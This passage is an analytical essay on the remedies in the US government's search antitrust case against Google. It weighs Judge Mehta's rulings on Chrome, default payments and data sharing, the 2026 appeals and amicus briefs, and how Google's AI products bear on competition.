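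Mehta was also "highly skeptical" that Google could sell Chrome without making the browser worse. He relied on Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, and Jason Nieh, a computer scientist who testified for Google. They said Chrome depends on Google's infrastructure for tasks such as signing users in, storing their data and protecting them from attacks. Mehta doubted that a new owner could replace all this, but he did not discuss the contrary testimony of James Mickens, the government's expert, in his reasons for refusing the sale. This is the least convincing part of his reasoning on Chrome, but the result does not depend on it, because even an easy sale would have failed the causation test.

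He dealt with Android more quickly. The plaintiffs wanted the option of forcing Google to sell it if competition had not increased after five years, but they offered no evidence that a sale was feasible or would help. Their own economist, Tasneem Chipty, agreed that the proposal "seemed to go too far".

Mehta sympathized with publishers but granted them no remedy. He called their loss of traffic an "increasingly existential problem" and agreed that they had no workable way to opt out of AI Overviews. But he rejected the proposed opt-out rule, which was weaker than the opt-in rule CJL had originally requested, because no publisher had testified and Google's treatment of publishers was not part of the violation. Chamber of Progress had raised the latter objection in 2024. Mehta also refused to ban exclusive content deals because the plaintiffs had not identified one.

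### Open Markets' objections

Lynn responded the same day in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025), calling the remedy "a slap on the wrist" and urging the Justice Department and the states to appeal. The institute's *Corner Newsletter* of 9 September gave more detailed objections and contrasted the ruling with the European Commission's threat a few days later to break up Google. Neither response mentioned the defeat on publishers.

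Lynn goes too far in saying that data sharing and the ban on exclusive contracts do "nothing" to right Google's wrongs. The ban stops the conduct that Mehta ruled illegal, and data sharing reduces an advantage that Google gained from that conduct. Lynn's dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier views. Radsch said in 2024 that licensing Google's search index could help news publishers, and Hanley suggested a similar remedy years earlier.

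The institute could reasonably reply that Mehta's version was much narrower than the one it had welcomed. Sharing data may also have little effect on Bing, Google's largest rival. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would shift Bing's share of desktop searches by only about 1%. Mehta thought that smaller search engines would benefit more, and that Bing might gain more on phones, where it is much weaker.

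Lynn also misrepresented one of the judge's reasons. He wrote that Mehta had described an order to sell "any component" of Google as "incredibly messy and highly risky". Mehta used those words only about selling Chrome, and followed them with specific technical reasons. He rejected the Android proposal on other grounds.

The newsletter's main legal argument was that Mehta had a duty to break Google's monopoly and failed to do so. *Microsoft* offers some support for this, since ending the monopoly was one of the four aims the department drew from that decision. When Mehta quoted the aims of a remedy, he listed only the other three. He also cited the appeals court's view that an exclusionary act does not automatically justify every measure that would increase competition.

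But if the law required him to end the monopoly immediately, the department had not asked for enough either. By the government's estimates, Google would have kept about 51% of US searches even after a payment ban and the sale of Chrome.

The Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *United Shoe* suggests a more realistic version of the duty. The Court allowed a trial judge to begin with milder remedies, but told him to consider stronger ones after the milder ones had failed to restore competition in ten years. This is probably the best defence of Mehta's approach, but it also gives the plaintiffs an argument for stronger remedies if his fail.

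Mehta banned exclusivity but let Google pay Apple and others for default status, which can still keep rivals out. The newsletter had a stronger point when it condemned him for allowing these payments, but it wrongly said they were for "exclusive installation".

Judge Mehta's caution is also hard to reconcile with a principle he cited in December, that courts should resolve doubts about a remedy in the government's favour. He was not sure a payment ban would cause the harms he feared, but he treated the risk as enough reason to refuse the ban. In his defence, much of the harm would have fallen on companies that were not defendants and on their customers.

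The newsletter also argued that Mehta was wrong to rely on AI to weaken Google, because Google is one of three companies that dominate AI. It did not explain how it measured dominance, and chatbot use at the time suggested that Google was not dominant. Google estimated in March 2025 that Gemini received 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and more than 200 million for Meta AI.

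But Google could also bring AI to people through its search engine. About 1.5 billion people were using AI Overviews, and US searches on Google had risen by 1.5 to 2% since their introduction. Mehta himself found that AI Overviews had potentially strengthened Google's position in search. These facts gave good reason to doubt that AI would weaken that position, even though Google did not dominate chatbots.

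However, the newsletter exaggerated Judge Mehta's confidence when it said he expected market forces to break Google's dominance soon. He wrote that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines, and his reasons for refusing to order a sale of Chrome had nothing to do with AI.

The newsletter's broadest claim was that consumer welfare thinking had misled Judge Mehta. It did influence him, as he feared that a payment ban would raise prices and reduce innovation, and that a sale would make Chrome worse for its users. Some defenders of the decision welcomed that influence. Moss (2025), in *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare in Deciding Remedies*, an article for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, said that Mehta had reined in a Justice Department that wanted to "restructure and quasi-regulate" online search. This criticism of regulation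 applies more to the remedies Mehta adopted than to a sale of Chrome, because data sharing and syndication need years of supervision, with a technical committee, annual checks on competitors and a cap that changes over time.

But consumer welfare does not explain most of his refusals. The causation test was the main obstacle to forcing Google to sell Chrome, and a lack of evidence counted heavily against the proposals on Android and publishers. Even his concern that a remedy should harm the public as little as possible is much older than Bork's book. He took it from the Supreme Court's 1911 decision against American Tobacco, which led to the company's breakup.

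## The 2026 appeal and the spread of Google's AI products

Google appealed on 16 January 2026. The Justice Department and the states filed a cross-appeal on 3 February, the day most of the judgment took effect. Both appeals are before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Microsoft*. Google wants the court to overturn the 2024 ruling and the remedy. The plaintiffs defend the ruling and most of the remedy, but they say Mehta was wrong to let Google keep paying for defaults.

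The plaintiffs did not appeal Judge Mehta's refusal to order a sale of Chrome. The American Economic Liberties Project's press release *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) describes the cross-appeal as seeking a sale, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) raises only the payment ban.

Google also asked Mehta to suspend its data-sharing and syndication duties during the appeal. He refused on 8 May but said Google could ask again once a competitor was set to receive the data, according to the chronology in Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*. So the limits on Google's contracts had applied for three months before any rival was ready to use the remedies meant to improve competing search engines. In October, Google told Mehta that the enforcers' plans for carrying out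 the judgment went beyond what he had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The same month, Google and the department jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the case priority and hear oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The department's final brief, filed on 21 October, still listed the argument as unscheduled. In August the American Economic Liberties Project had expected it in early 2027, with a possible appeal to the Supreme Court after that.

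### The legal case for a payment ban

The department relies mainly on *du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company's unlawful purchase of General Motors stock. The trial judge had refused to make du Pont sell the shares because the taxes and the effect on share prices would hurt innocent stockholders. The Supreme Court ordered the sale, holding that a judge must first decide which remedies would be effective and may weigh hardship to others only when choosing among the effective ones.

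According to the department, Mehta skipped the first step, which was to decide whether competition could recover without a payment ban, even though he thought allowing the payments might weaken his other remedies. He had also found in 2024 that sharing revenue with Apple discouraged it from building its own search engine, and the judgment leaves that disincentive in place. Google can also keep spending the extra revenue from its illegal contracts on new deals. State enforcers said in their brief that this left Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported.

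A study by Allcott and colleagues estimated that users would be worse off if Google lost its defaults. The department has a good answer, which is that the study did not measure the long-run benefits of restoring competition. A monopolist's product may be better partly because its contracts held rivals back, so users could be worse off at first when they switch. If judges treated that loss as a reason for caution, the most entrenched monopolists would get the weakest remedies.

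The department and the Open Markets Institute differ on consumer welfare. The institute had blamed consumer welfare thinking for Mehta's decision in its newsletter. The department says that he had the right goal, but that Congress chose competition as the way to reach it. The department's argument is easier for a court to accept because the judges would not have to abandon the prevailing standard.

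*du Pont* is an imperfect match for the search case. Selling the General Motors shares would undo the unlawful purchase itself, whereas Mehta has already banned the exclusive terms at the centre of the case. He also worried that a payment ban might not work, because Apple and others could keep Google as the default anyway.

The D.C. Circuit could send the issue back to Mehta with instructions to apply the right test, as the department has asked. He could then impose a full ban, or a partial one if that would also be effective and do less harm to companies such as Mozilla. He could also refuse again if he explains why the existing remedies are enough.

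### Open Markets narrows its demand

The institute's amicus brief, filed on 4 August 2026, supports the plaintiffs on payments. Its author, Tara Pincock, argues that Google's payments work as exclusive dealing because no competitor can afford to match them. She said in the institute's statement on the brief, *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search*, that a remedy fails if a monopolist can "keep writing the same checks that built" its monopoly.

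This can happen without an exclusivity clause. Suppose the same searches in Safari would earn Google $100 in advertising but a rival only $60, because Google has more advertisers and better data. Google could pay Apple $70 and keep $30. The rival could not match that offer even by handing over everything it earned. Apple would be free to switch, but it would receive at least $10 less.

The annual contracts and mixed defaults that Mehta ordered let rivals bid more often and bid for a single device, but they do not change how much each search is worth to each company. Mehta's findings support Pincock on this point, since Mehta had concluded that no offer from Microsoft could have won Apple's default.

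But the highest bidder also wins in ordinary competition, sometimes because it has the best product. Pincock's argument is therefore strongest if Google's ability to outbid others comes largely from its illegal contracts, and Mehta declined to calculate how much of it does.

The institute asked the court to uphold the order on Google's distribution agreements and reconsider the refusal to ban payments, according to MLex's *Google should have to end revenue-sharing program, Open Markets tells US court* (2026). Neither MLex's summary nor the institute's own statement mentions a sale of Chrome, CJL's first demand in 2024. The institute seems to have narrowed its request to the issue the plaintiffs raised.

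That makes sense tactically, because appeals courts seldom take up issues that only an outside group has raised. It also focuses on the remedy that the department had expected to shift more searches. The American Antitrust Institute announced a similar request the same day in *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy*. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026) went further and asked that Mehta revisit the sale of Chrome.

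The institute still supports breakups. In a separate case about ad tech, the software that publishers and advertisers use to trade advertising space, it asked the court to make Google sell AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space, and DFP, which publishers use to manage the space they sell. In the institute's *OMI Urges Court to Require Google Divestitures in Ad Tech Monopoly Case*, Pincock said that anything less than "full divestiture" would leave the public vulnerable.

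Leonie Brinkema, the judge in that case, refused to order either sale, in an opinion made public on 16 September 2026. The institute's legal director compared the two decisions the next day in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). He wrote that Google had paid Apple and others to keep rivals out of search, while in ad tech it had forced publishers to use DFP if they wanted access to AdX. Both judges had ruled the conduct illegal but left Google with its "competitive weapons".

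On search, Vaheesan too focused on the payments. He thought Apple, Samsung and Verizon could manage without Google's money and that Mehta had worried about them needlessly. This is persuasive for large companies but less so for Mozilla, which feared for Firefox. Vaheesan also overstated the 2024 ruling when he wrote that Google had paid its partners instead of continuing to improve its search tools, since Mehta found that Google had done both.

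The ad tech decision made the narrower strategy of seeking a payment ban look more realistic, because a ban would leave Google's businesses intact. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### Google and its supporters reply

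Google's broadest answer is that it won its position fairly. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it wrote in a filing that MediaPost covered in *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google also argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it leaves a partner free to deal with rivals. If the D.C. Circuit agreed, it would reject Pincock's argument and much of the 2024 ruling.

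The department replies that the same court treated agreements on defaults as exclusive in *Microsoft*, and asks why Google paid so much for defaults if rivals had no chance of winning them. Google's first exclusive deal with Apple followed concern that Yahoo might replace Google.

On the remedy, Google says Mehta should have worked out how much its rivals would have grown without the contracts, and limited the remedy to restoring that growth. The department answers that nobody can reliably reconstruct how a changing industry would have developed over more than a decade. It cites a 2025 decision in which another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, made Google open its Play Store's app catalogue to competing app stores. Google objected that some of the store's advantages were lawful, but the court held that a remedy can affect lawful advantages too.

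The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, supports Google on the remedy. In its brief, the foundation objects that Google must now share data and search results with its competitors, even though the plaintiffs never claimed that refusing to do so was illegal. It also thinks courts are poorly equipped to supervise prices and access for six years.

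The foundation's argument about consistency is stronger. Mehta rejected the payment ban partly because its benefits were uncertain, but he ordered data sharing without calculating how much of Google's data came from the illegal contracts. The foundation says data sharing is no more closely linked to the violation than the remedies he refused. This criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether he should have dropped data sharing, as the foundation wants, or added a payment ban, as the plaintiffs want.

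The foundation's objection to including AI companies is weaker. It points out that Mehta never found Google's contracts had shut those companies out, and that OpenAI had about 85% of the market by its own account. But the purpose of including them is to protect potential challengers to Google's search monopoly, whether or not the old contracts harmed them. The D.C. Circuit approved a similar approach in 2004, when it upheld an order making Microsoft disclose technical information to makers of server software. Microsoft's failure to disclose that information had played no part in the finding against it.

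Google tries to distinguish *Microsoft* by saying that chatbots, unlike the software in that case, do not help other search engines compete. The department replies that chatbots can lead users to search engines and also threaten Google directly. It adds that Google had proposed extending the contract restrictions to AI products.

### Have AI companies disciplined Google?

Mehta allowed the payments partly because he hoped that well-funded AI companies could challenge Google. Since then, Google has become a much stronger competitor in AI.

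Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% by August 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, which does not say who compiled the figures. The group also reports that the Gemini app has 950 million monthly users, just behind ChatGPT's 1 billion. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT received more than eight times as many daily queries as Gemini. User and query counts are not directly comparable, but Google has clearly closed much of the gap. The 85% share that the Washington Legal Foundation cites for OpenAI comes from the 2025 decision and is probably out of date.

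These numbers also partly support Google's case. ChatGPT still has more users, and a market in which one product can quadruple its share in under two years is much less static than search was. Google is also weaker among businesses that pay to build on AI models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Google had 21% of the revenue from these businesses at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had about two-thirds, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*.

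The figures offer less support for Mehta's hope that AI would weaken Google, because Google is the company catching up. Some of the other companies he saw as potential challengers also depend on Google. The American Economic Liberties Project says that Anthropic has committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, and that Meta uses Gemini so heavily that Google imposed limits.

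Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, two technology policy specialists, argued in another amicus brief that Google's search profits had paid for its AI work, including the $650 million purchase of the AI lab DeepMind. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can benefit when a rival succeeds. This supports the institute's fear that one monopoly could help create another. But the money could have come from lawful search profits as well as unlawful ones.

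Apple's deal with Google is the clearest setback for Mehta's expectations. At the remedies trial, Apple's Eddy Cue had said that AI companies showed promise as rivals to Google for the Safari default. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Apple confirmed this at its developer conference in June. The American Economic Liberties Project puts the price at $1 billion and regards the deal as part of a wider relationship in which Google subsidises Apple's use of Google products.

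That is possible, but in the Siri deal Apple is paying Google, whereas in the search contracts Google pays Apple. Apple may simply have preferred Gemini's quality or price. Even so, the deal gives Google another route to iPhone users, and it shows that competition among AI companies will not necessarily make Apple less reliant on Google.

Google can also use AI Overviews to reach people who never choose a chatbot. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, found them on 43.1% of Google searches in May 2026. Adthena, a search advertising company, found them on 18% of US searches in June. PPC Land reported both figures but found no published explanation for the difference. Similarweb also estimated that AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search, received 279 million visits in May.

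The effect on publishers is better established. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, clicks on unpaid search results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. Clicks on ads did not change. The experiment did not cover phones, but it is strong evidence for the institute's complaint that Google's AI takes readers away from publishers. It also suggests that Google can answer more questions itself without losing advertising clicks.

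Google's hold on search is harder to measure. The American Economic Liberties Project says the company's share of US general search "shows no signs of shrinking", citing a chart of the visits that search engines send to other websites, where Google is still far ahead. But such a chart doesn't count questions people now ask chatbots instead, or searches that end with an AI Overview. Google could keep its share of general search while losing some queries to ChatGPT.

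It was also early to judge the remedy. The contract restrictions had been in force for six months when the group published its assessment, and Mehta had expected data sharing to take about a year to set up. Sharma (2026) argued in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies could succeed even if Google remained the leading search engine. Google's unchanged share after six months suggests that contract restrictions alone do not work quickly, but it is little evidence of whether data sharing will work.

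Most of this evidence may have limited effect on the appeal, because appeals courts normally review a decision on the record the trial judge had. It would matter more if the case returned to Mehta, who had said he might reconsider a payment ban. The department argues that waiting is risky because Google could use its payments to hold back AI rivals before he acts.

### Other routes in Europe and Britain

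European regulators have pursued some of the remedies that Mehta refused or limited. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. The Commission aimed to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features and share search data with competitors, and it was considering whether chatbot makers should be eligible for that data.

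The same month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews, an opt-out similar to the one Mehta had rejected. Neither regulator had to show that its measures would repair the harm from an earlier antitrust violation. Mehta had rejected the American proposals on Chrome and publishers because they did not meet that requirement.
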